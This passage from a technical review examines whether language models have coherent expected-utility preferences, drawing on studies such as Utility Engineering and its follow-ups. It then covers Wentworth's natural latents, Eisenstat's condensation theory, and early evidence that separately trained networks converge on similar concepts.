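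The selection theorems don't apply here, because the transformer has no actions to choose. Even computational mechanics implies only that an optimal predictor must retain whatever helps predict the rest of the orbit, such as the planet's position and velocity and the strength of the star's pull. Such a predictor doesn't need a general formula for gravity, and Kepler described planetary orbits accurately without one. If a world model only has to give roughly correct probabilities for what happens next, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a transformer that predicts orbits accurately may have an excellent one. Vafa and colleagues were looking for a compact law that also works for new questions, and none of these theorems implies that a capable system must learn one.

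## Coherent preferences in language models

While world models and belief states concern what a system knows, expected utility theory concerns how it chooses. Yudkowsky used the theory in 2021 to predict that capable networks would roughly multiply values by probabilities. Since 2025, researchers have given language models thousands of choices to see whether a single utility function can describe the answers. In these studies, a model "prefers" one option to another if it usually chooses the first, whatever happens inside the model.

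### From a theorem to a prediction

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. It has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N, and likewise for indifference.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
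- *Independence*: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a mixture of L and N to the same mixture of M and N.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function U exists such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when

Σ p_L(x) U(x) > Σ p_M(x) U(x)

where the sums run over all outcomes x. Only the zero and the unit of U are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, a fig to a pear, and an apple to a fig, and will pay 10 cents for each swap it likes. Starting with an apple, it pays for a pear, then for a fig, then for an apple. It ends up with an apple again and 30 cents less, and after 100 rounds it has lost $30. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher utility than itself.

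People working on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse than an available alternative. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't refer to such strategies.

The gap is clearest for completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a fig with 10 cents to a plain fig, but has no preference between a pear and either of them. Its preferences are incomplete, because if it were indifferent between the pear and the plain fig, it would prefer the fig with 10 cents to the pear. The agent might swap the fig and the 10 cents for a pear, and then the pear for a plain fig, which would leave it 10 cents poorer. But it can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one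 it has already given up, even though no utility function describes its preferences.

One reply is that the theorems gain empirical content when combined with a premise about selection, as in Wentworth's prediction about bacteria. If inconsistent choices lose reward during training, training should remove them. More thoroughly trained models should then have fewer cycles in their preferences and come closer to maximizing expected utility.

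The premise that training selects for coherent preferences is doubtful for language models. Most of their training rewards predicting text or giving answers that graders approve of, and hardly anyone offers them a series of trades. Training on long tasks might create some pressure, since a programming agent that preferred layout X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X could reorganize the same files forever. But that pressure would apply to preferences about files, not to preferences about unrelated things such as world poverty or kayaks. An agent that already avoids losses would also face no selection pressure to make incomplete preferences complete.

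### The utility engineering study

The best-known test is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. They used an algorithm to pick the most informative pairs, and generally asked about each pair ten times in each order.

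They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84.

Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices better. The share of triples that formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, whereas 25 per cent would be expected from random choices.

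A fall in cycles might only mean less noise. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes but gets each comparison wrong independently with probability ε. The probability of a cycle is then ε(1 − ε), which is 9 per cent if ε is 0.1 and about 1 per cent if ε is 0.01. Anyone who expected larger models to read questions more reliably would have expected fewer cycles. Many of the comparisons are also easy, since one of the 500 outcomes is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

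To test whether models' preferences follow expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options. If $100 has a fitted utility of 1 and $0 has −1, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0. The average gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models grew. It also shrank for events whose probabilities the models had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028. For these events, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

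This result is more interesting than the one about cycles, but it doesn't test the theorem directly. The Thurstonian scale comes from how consistently a model chooses, while the theorem's scale comes from how it trades off risks. An agent that meets all four conditions could have fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 2 but weigh risks as if the values were 0, 1 and 8, and so fail this test. A direct test would check independence by adding the same third outcome to both sides of a choice and seeing whether the preference changed.

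Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Indifference and option order

In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) suggests that the question format was partly responsible. It compares a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favour one country, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale produced a ranking of countries, but GPT-4o consistently valued all lives equally on the five-point scale. Mazeika wrote, in a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange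 rates much closer to 1.

Expected utility theory allows indifference, but an indifferent agent has no reason to favour the same country repeatedly when there is no neutral option. If an agent that seemed indifferent does this, its apparent utilities depend on the format of the question as well as on the outcomes.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48 and 100 per cent of the time when questions about their preferences allowed those answers. Answering "depends" may indicate incomplete preferences, which a forced choice can't reveal.

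The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines choices between earlier and later rewards in 30 models. In the worst cases, fewer than 10 per cent of answers stayed the same when the two options were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes pick "A", or "B", regardless of which option it labels, and argued that this reflects indifference when a model has to choose. Averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. But it also removes an inconsistency that a trader might exploit if the model would pay to get whichever option came first, though none of these questions involved paying.

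### Follow-up studies with newer models

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to start on whatever task they chose. When the options were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The correlation was −0.67, and leaving out models with a strong position bias weakened it to −0.60. For work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation among models without a strong bias was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model with cycles is incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair description of the models' choices, but if the trend comes largely from weak models that keep picking the same letter, it is little evidence about the values of strong ones.

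A harder test is whether preferences extend sensibly to new options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, it should also prefer the improved A to B. A series of seven comparisons passes if the model never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The percentages that passed were:

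| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one, so coherence did not rise consistently with size. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but not GLM-4.5. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, they nearly always picked the better one, so they could rank the versions correctly.

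The test is strict in that one small dip fails a whole series, even though a curve that never changed direction accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. But it would also pass a model that ignored the improvements and gave the same answer all seven times. Opus 4.6's high score is partly a sign of such insensitivity, since its curves were nearly flat and only about 60 per cent of its series showed a reliable trend, compared with 77 per cent for all models.

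In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked whether the remaining inconsistency is just noise. If a model usually picks i over j and j over k, then under the usual kind of noise it should pick i over k at least as often as it picks i over j or j over k, whichever is more frequent. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more than a single noisy ranking would allow, even with the wording and order fixed.

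This result is consistent with Mazeika's model, which gives each outcome its own variance. If three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5, the first beats the second with probability 0.84 but the third with probability only 0.69. Preferences on a single utility scale can therefore break the rule. They can't form a cycle, but Chawla and colleagues found some cycles. In a dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

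They propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another at random. Suppose there are three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and the model uses each a third of the time. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3. In the car dilemmas, the fitted number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. But the method also found nearly five rankings in one model's answers about which of two cities has more people. Those rankings can hardly be five sets of values, so some of them may reflect different ways of guessing.

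### Whether preferences guide actions

Expected utility theory is about action, so a ranking that affects only a model's answers to questions about preferences would be weak confirmation of the theory. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of the held-out choices of seven models. They then asked the same models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

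The models could do better, because the versions they wrote when told to try hard were preferred 77 per cent of the time. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that the same instruction had made no difference on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, which is why the researchers switched to writing. A model might not believe in the sponsor. But work done for a harmful cause won only 40 per cent of comparisons against work with no cause attached, so the models did not always ignore the promises. Safety training may explain that exception.

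Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found evidence on the other side. They had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation was still 0.53 when it could use a clock as a source of random numbers, because it often decided what the number meant after seeing it. It fell to 0.14 with a coin-flipping tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly measure what a model thinks is good for the user, but they do predict choices that the user had asked to be random.

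*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to Yudkowsky's prediction. Models estimated the probability that a patient was ill, and separately chose to diagnose illness, diagnose health or defer. The researchers then worked out which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferring best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 0.3, the expected penalties are 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer.

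Between 61 and 82 per cent of decisions matched the fitted costs, but only 24 to 60 per cent matched the models' stated costs. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the match with newly fitted costs rose to between 85 and 100 per cent.

These figures are weaker evidence of multiplication than they seem. With the costs above, the best policy is to diagnose health below a probability of 0.125, diagnose illness above 0.5 and defer in between. Any other pair of cutoffs fits some set of costs, so a model that followed two cutoffs without weighing probabilities against costs would still score 100 per cent. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a low enough cost of deferral trivially explains. Adding the probability to the prompt changed the apparent costs, which shouldn't happen if a model has stable values and only its information improves.

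Preferences also changed between questionnaires and games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered one-off questions than when they played strategic games.

### Coherence or imitation

Yudkowsky's prediction came before the data, so the decline in cycles is a temporally novel success. It is a small one, because a well-informed person without the theory would also have expected the decline. Most people rank most things consistently, and a network that gets better at predicting what people write should get better at reproducing their rankings. Both explanations predict fewer cycles in larger models, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

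Other findings favour imitation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, which they suggested was due to shared training data. Coherence alone would not make models agree, because it allows any utility function. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. They could not explain this by the models' training, which often rewards tedious work, but the models may be imitating people, who often complain about such work in writing. Ajayi and colleagues found the least coherence on religion and personal freedom, where about 40 per cent of series passed, and the most on the protection of life, where 68 per cent passed without reasoning and 89 per cent with it. People disagree more about religion than about protecting life, and a mixture of authors can produce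 cycles even when each author is consistent, as the example with three rankings shows.

In Mazeika's study, larger models came closer to discounting delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people typically do. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because it values them at $470 and $455. A trader could therefore charge it to swap the $1,000 for the $1,080, then charge it again a year later to swap back. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test for such reversals, and an agent that is unsure how likely a delayed payment is to fail can discount in this way without being inconsistent. Still, if training removed exploitable preferences, we would expect larger models to move away from this pattern.

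Comparing models before and after the later stages of training could help, but there is little evidence so far. Ajayi and colleagues tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text, and 10 per cent of its series passed, compared with 79.5 per cent for the finished model. These pass rates are not directly comparable, because they scored the earlier version by its exact probabilities, where any dip, however small, counts as a failure, while the finished model's win rates came from 20 answers each and could easily tie. On the measure that tolerates small dips, both versions scored about 0.96. The order was probably there already, and later training mainly made the choices more decisive.

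An experiment could separate the explanations by making the preferences in the human text incoherent. Researchers would invent three goods and train models of several sizes on text whose authors usually choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. They would then train half the models on trading tasks with other invented goods, where cyclic choices lose reward, and the rest on similar tasks where they don't. They would then test all the models on the original three goods.

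If models only imitate, the cycle should survive in both groups, and larger models should reproduce it more faithfully. If selection removes exploitable preferences in general, the cycle should disappear in the first group, even though those models never lost anything by trading the original goods. If the cycle faded with model size in both groups, coherence would increase with capability even though the training data contain the cycle, which few people would expect without the theory. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but a first version would need only small transformers like those in the work on belief states.

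## Natural latents and when concepts can be translated

Language models may come to share preferences because they learn from much the same text. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that many different minds learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same concepts. If it is true, a person, a neural network and an alien that had all learned about forests would each have something like the concept of a tree. Wentworth has worked on the idea since about 2020. He hopes people will be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI and use them to specify its goals.

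Observations can support this hypothesis without any mathematics. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing the words. Researchers have also found human-like concepts inside neural networks. The mathematics addresses when we can be sure that one mind's concept has a counterpart in another's. This is hard to establish because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued, two theories can make all the same predictions and still describe completely different unobserved mechanisms.

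In a March 2023 review, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated the hypothesis from the mathematics and split the hypothesis into claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that minds keep only a small, common stock of information. Different minds might track a gear's speed, temperature or mass, but none would track the jitter of a particular atom. The second is that this stock comes in separate pieces, so that minds use speed and temperature rather than some arbitrary product of the two. The third is that a mind without a certain concept can easily learn it, as someone who has never seen snow learns what it is on the first snowy day.

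### Information at a distance

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the game in which people whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is yes or no, and each person gets it wrong with probability 0.1. After one step, the message carries 0.53 bits of information about the original. After ten steps, it carries 0.008 bits.

More generally, the amount of information about the original can't grow from one person to the next, and it can't fall below zero. It must therefore approach a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost nothing. So any information that survives many steps must pass through the later ones almost perfectly.

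A box of gas behaves similarly over time. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds, until only conserved quantities, such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, are useful for prediction. People already describe gases using these quantities, and a much more intelligent observer could hardly do better.

Noisy information can survive if there are enough copies of it. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two more to match each of those, and so on, making a small random error every time. The average length changes less with each generation, and it typically differs from the original length by no more than the error of a single cut.

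The theorem proves less than these examples suggest. One reader pointed out that it only rules out a chain losing information forever. It doesn't imply that the surviving information is brief or a recognizable quantity like temperature, and it also holds for a chain that passes on everything perfectly. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same objection to Wentworth, who had cited the theorem as evidence that distant things interact only through short summaries. They added that most useful concepts work at moderate distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone across the room but not to someone in another galaxy.

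### Two agents who make the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't need a long chain. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same world, and they give the same probabilities to every possible outcome of two observations, X₁ and X₂. But each model has its own latent variable, which must account for the whole relationship between the observations. Alice wants to be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that his latent determines hers.

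The answer depends on two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the latent Λ, the observations are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
- *Redundancy*: each observation alone determines the latent, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits someone who knows X₁ would still need to know Λ. A natural latent is one that meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close, because we can find it from any small region of the gas, and once we know it, studying one region gives us almost no more information about distant ones.

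For a simpler case, suppose that two newspapers, the Herald and the Gazette, both report whether the local team won last night, and each prints its own crossword. Call the result *B*, and let a win and a loss be equally likely. *B* is a natural latent because Alice can learn it from either paper, and once she knows it, reading the Herald gives her no more information about the Gazette.

Bob might use a different latent, such as the whole text of the Gazette. This also mediates, since someone who knows everything in the Gazette can learn nothing more about it from the Herald. Bob's latent includes a crossword that Alice's leaves out, but it also includes *B*. If Alice's latent were *B* together with the Herald's crossword, it would mediate too, but Bob could not work out the Herald's crossword from his latent.

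The central theorem is that any mediating latent determines every redundant latent. To see why, let *M* be a mediating latent and *R* a redundant one, and fix a value of *M*. The observations are then independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. *R* is both a function of X₁ and a function of X₂, so it is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so *R* has just one possible value for each value of *M*.

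If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent mediates by assumption, his determines hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in how they label the possibilities.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that natural latents are the only ones with this guarantee. Bob may choose X₁ itself as his latent, so Alice needs a latent that X₁ determines. He may instead choose X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

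The converse relies on letting Bob use any latent, however wasteful. A mind with limited memory would be unlikely to store an entire newspaper to remember a score. If we knew that Bob's latents were economical, other latents of Alice's might also have counterparts in his model. So the theorem shows what Alice needs if she knows nothing about which latents Bob tends to use, but it doesn't show that all other concepts fail to translate.

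### Misprints and biased coins

Real observations rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem also covers errors:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is how much the observations still reveal about each other once we know *M*. The other two are redundancy errors.

Suppose the Gazette misprints the result with probability 0.1, and Alice's latent is the result in the Herald. It still mediates perfectly, and the Herald still determines it, but a reader of the Gazette can't be sure of it. The remaining redundancy error is

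−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

This is nearly half of the single bit that *B* contains. Bob could use the result in the Gazette as his latent, since it also mediates. He would then disagree with Alice about the winner one time in ten. If the Gazette were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the error would be 0.08 bits.

If misprints are possible, no exact natural latent exists. Every combination of printed results can occur, so only a constant is certain to come out the same from both papers, and a constant can't explain why the papers usually agree. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is always the same in both observations and accounts for everything they have in common.

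In the example Wentworth and Lorell work out in full, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates between the two batches, and the majority in the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. The error is only 0.058 bits, because the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06.

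The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, or 0.058 if one tracks the two redundancy errors separately. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the bound is reasonably tight.

The bias itself is a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long series of rolls, but they don't calculate the error. No finite number of flips or rolls determines a bias exactly, so an agent has to round it. Suppose Alice sorts coins into bands by their chance of heads: 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20, and so on. Bob uses 5 to 15, 15 to 25, and so on. His bands work about as well as hers, but a coin in his 15 to 25 band is equally likely to be in Alice's 10 to 20 band or her 20 to 30 band, so she needs one more bit to know which.

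For batches of 1,000 flips, the theorem's bound here is about 1.5 bits, so it allows the mismatch. More flips would let Alice and Bob use narrower bands, but the edges would not have to line up any better. They would agree closely about how biased each coin is but still sort coins into different categories. The theorem therefore gives little support to the hypothesis's claim that concepts come in separate pieces.

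Much of this would have been familiar to information theorists. In the 1970s Péter Gács and János Körner studied the most information that two people can both work out, each from their own observation alone, and Aaron Wyner studied the least information that makes two observations independent. These two amounts are equal exactly when a natural latent exists. Gács and Körner also showed that even a little noise can reduce the first amount to zero, as the misprints do. Wentworth and Lorell add the application to minds with different concepts, with a guarantee Alice can check using only her own model.

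### The 2023 critiques

Chan, Lang and Jenner, and separately Soares, wrote their critiques before Wentworth developed natural latents. His main definition at the time used resampling, which repeatedly picks one of many variables at random and redraws it from its distribution given all the others. Any information that survives must have been present in more than one place. Wentworth sketched a proof that, once the surviving information is known, sufficiently remote variables provide no further information about any finite quantity.

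Soares shared Wentworth's hope for a theory of this kind and questioned him about it throughout a trip of about 36 hours. He concluded that the theorem was probably true but applied only to infinitely many variables. There are only finitely many windows, so the theorem couldn't explain a concept like "window".

If we redraw the first 1,000 flips of Carol's coin one at a time, each given the other 999, they will eventually go through every possible sequence. In the long run, no information about the original flips remains, even though 1,000 flips are plenty to estimate the bias. With infinitely many flips, redrawing any finite number of them leaves the overall frequency of heads unchanged, so we can still recover the bias.

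Soares made a related complaint about another theorem, which describes the mathematical form a system must have if a short summary captures everything relevant in the data. The theorem assumes that such a summary exists, but Soares wanted to know why one exists so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he hadn't paid enough attention to it.

He also accepted most of the objections from Chan, Lang and Jenner. He said that finite cases were harder than he had expected, and that he had once claimed too much about short summaries. But he defended publishing sketches rather than full proofs, because making a definition precise too early can mean doing careful work on the wrong definition.

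The theorems of 2025 answer the critics' objection that the theory was useless for any finite case. They apply to as few as two observations, come with complete proofs, and specify how large the errors can be. The theory now gives numbers for coins and newspapers. This is real progress on a problem within the theory, but it is not yet a successful prediction about minds.

### Agreeing on what to observe

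Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose the midpoint between two particles is equally likely to be about 10 metres to the left or to the right of a post, and the particles are always within a metre or two of each other. If the variables are the two positions, we can tell from either one which side of the post the particles are on, so the variables share one bit of information. But we could also describe the same particles by their midpoint and the distance between them. If the distance doesn't depend on the side, these two variables share no information.

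Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division because things mostly influence what is near them, so variables that mix distant places are unnatural. His critics answered that physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass, which is such a variable.

The 2025 paper avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob agree on X₁ and X₂ in advance. Its theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but requires Alice and Bob to give X₁ and X₂ exactly the same probabilities. An AI that predicts some part of the world much better than people do would not meet this condition there, which is where people would most like to understand its concepts.

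Redundancy is also too strict for many everyday concepts. No one can tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not a natural latent over atoms. Larger pieces work better, since a paw or a few cells containing DNA would be enough to tell. A weaker condition, requiring only that the latent remain recoverable when any single part is missing, seems too weak, because people can recognize a dog when most of it is hidden.

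### Whether minds find natural latents

The theorems cover the information in a latent but not the computation needed to use it. Suppose Alice's latent is a very long number, and Bob's is the same number after a scrambling operation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to undo. Each latent determines the other, so they are equivalent under the theorem, yet nobody could translate Bob's into Alice's. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this problem in 2023, and Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, still lists the representation of concepts as an open question. He adds that natural latents might show which quantities belong in a law about gases but reveal little about the law itself.

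None of the theorems implies that training produces natural latents, either. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that it does. A natural latent contains nothing beyond what every mediating latent must contain, so a system with limited capacity would save space by using it. It also contains everything that both observations reveal, so tracking it would help a system that had to cope with missing inputs. Both arguments are sensible, but they need a premise about what training rewards, as does Nayebi's result that agents with minimal memories must draw the same distinctions.

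Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would also include a vast number of other concepts, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. The theorems are compatible with this. If a forest contains a thousand natural latents, the theorems guarantee that Alice's concept of bark has a counterpart in any model that explains the relevant observations, but they don't guarantee that Bob models bark.

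In an early application of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months around the beginning of 2024 trying to build an image editor that worked by changing natural latents inside an image-generating network. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure because they had taken shortcuts at every stage.

The history of science might offer an easier test. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that if an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, its natural latents for those parts should survive into any new theory that explains the same relationship. Temperature fits this pattern because it can be measured in any part of a gas at equilibrium, and it outlived the belief that heat is a fluid. Historians could take a list of old scientific concepts, have people who don't know the theory judge how redundant each one was, and see whether the redundant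 ones survived more often. A sceptic would also expect measurable quantities to survive, so historians should compare concepts that were equally easy to measure.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, approaches the same question by looking at how information is organized. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask questions from a known list, often several at once, and a clerk looks up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

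*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words then follow, each equally likely to be either of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each word has its own notebook, someone who asks about the first two words gets 2 + 2 = 4 bits, but the two words contain only 3 bits between them because they share a topic. If the topic has a separate notebook, the same person gets 1 bit for the topic and 1 bit to identify each word, which makes 3.

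In general, the cost of a set of questions *S* is

cost(*S*) = Σ H(notebook | notebooks above it) ≥ H(answers to *S*)

The sum covers every notebook with a tag in *S*. The notebooks above a given one have all its tags and at least one more. A condensation is perfect if the sum equals the entropy of the answers for every possible set of questions. Among other things, this requires that any single answer a notebook helps with is enough to work out the notebook's contents, a condition much like redundancy. In Kirchner's example, the word "cat" reveals the topic.

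Condensation can describe concepts that apply to only part of the data. Suppose a third newspaper, from out of town, reports the match result *B* along with its own crossword. The Herald and the Gazette also report who won the mayoral election, *C*. No natural latent exists for all three papers, because it would have to include *C* to explain why the Herald and the Gazette agree about the election, and *C* can't be worked out from the third paper. In a condensation, *B* has a notebook with tags for all three papers, and *C* has one with tags for only the Herald and the Gazette.

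Eisenstat proved that, for any two perfect condensations of the same data, the combined contents of a notebook and all those above it in one condensation determine the corresponding contents in the other. This doesn't hold for individual notebooks. Instead of *C*, someone could record whether the match and the election produced one of two combinations, such as a home win with a Labour mayor or a home defeat with a Conservative one. Anyone who knows *B* can recover *C* from this, so the total description length is the same. But if *B* and *C* are independent and each has two equally likely values, nobody can infer anything about *C* from the new notebook alone. The theorem therefore allows a notebook that hardly anyone would regard as a natural concept.

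Gillen and Chiang (2026) worked out how the two theories fit together in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. Any natural latent yields a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a good condensation yields a natural latent for any group of observations with no further structure within it, as with the match result for the Herald and the third newspaper. The rule that two natural latents determine each other is a special case of Eisenstat's result. This unification is modest, since both theories were meant to explain shared concepts.

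Both theories also assume that people agree on the variables in advance, and neither accounts for the work of computing answers. Condensation adds a model of how people use information, which Demski finds artificial. If each visitor asked only one question, the desk could keep a complete answer to each in its own notebook, and nobody would need shared concepts. Such concepts appear in the theory only because visitors ask several questions at once and the clerk follows fixed rules. Natural latents don't require a model of how questions are asked, but they do require a single latent to explain everything the observations have in common.

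Sometimes neither theory yields any concepts. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Any two of the three are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve more than one of them. Three separate notebooks use 3 bits, but the three variables together contain only 2, so no perfect condensation exists. There is also no natural latent for all three.

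Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for conditions looser than perfection that still produce agreement. In one of his examples, each observation is the sum of rolls from two dice out of a large collection, and the latents are the biases of the dice. He calls the example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones. Even a tree in a picture is a difficult case, because its overall position should be recoverable without looking closely at every branch, but the branches may be so large that leaving one out makes the tree hard to place.

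Eisenstat expects only a loose match between different summaries of a random walk, in which a point repeatedly moves one step up or down. Two people could summarize the same walk by recording the point's position at a few moments, then at moments in between, and so on. If they choose different moments, none of one person's records corresponds exactly to any of the other's, but a few of one person's records would usually be enough to estimate any single record of the other's. Many real concepts may be like this, with each word in one language needing several from another to translate it.

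Kirchner has computed condensation scores for features of small language models but hasn't tested whether good condensations agree. He suggests training two feature-finding programs on the same model from different random starting points, then checking whether they find the same concepts and connect them to the same parts of the text. Testing the theory, rather than the programs' general reliability, would also require showing that agreement rises as the condensation scores approach perfection, and that it rises more with these scores than with ordinary measures of how well the features describe the data.

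## Convergent concepts across trained networks

Machine learning researchers were comparing separately trained networks years before Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. Their findings up to that point are the baseline for judging any later success, because someone who knew those findings would already have expected a good deal of similarity between networks.

### What image networks had already shown

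In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple learned layer in between. The combination performed well even when one network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) lists this work among many signs of convergence. Another is a 2019 finding by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that larger image networks resembled each other more than smaller ones did. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites a 2018 finding that networks were more alike when they had learned a general rule than when they had memorized their training examples.

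In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues reported detectors for edges and curves in several image networks with different designs. They suggested that networks might generally develop the same features, but called their evidence anecdotal. Edge detectors also have a simple explanation, since they are an efficient way to describe small patches of almost any natural image.

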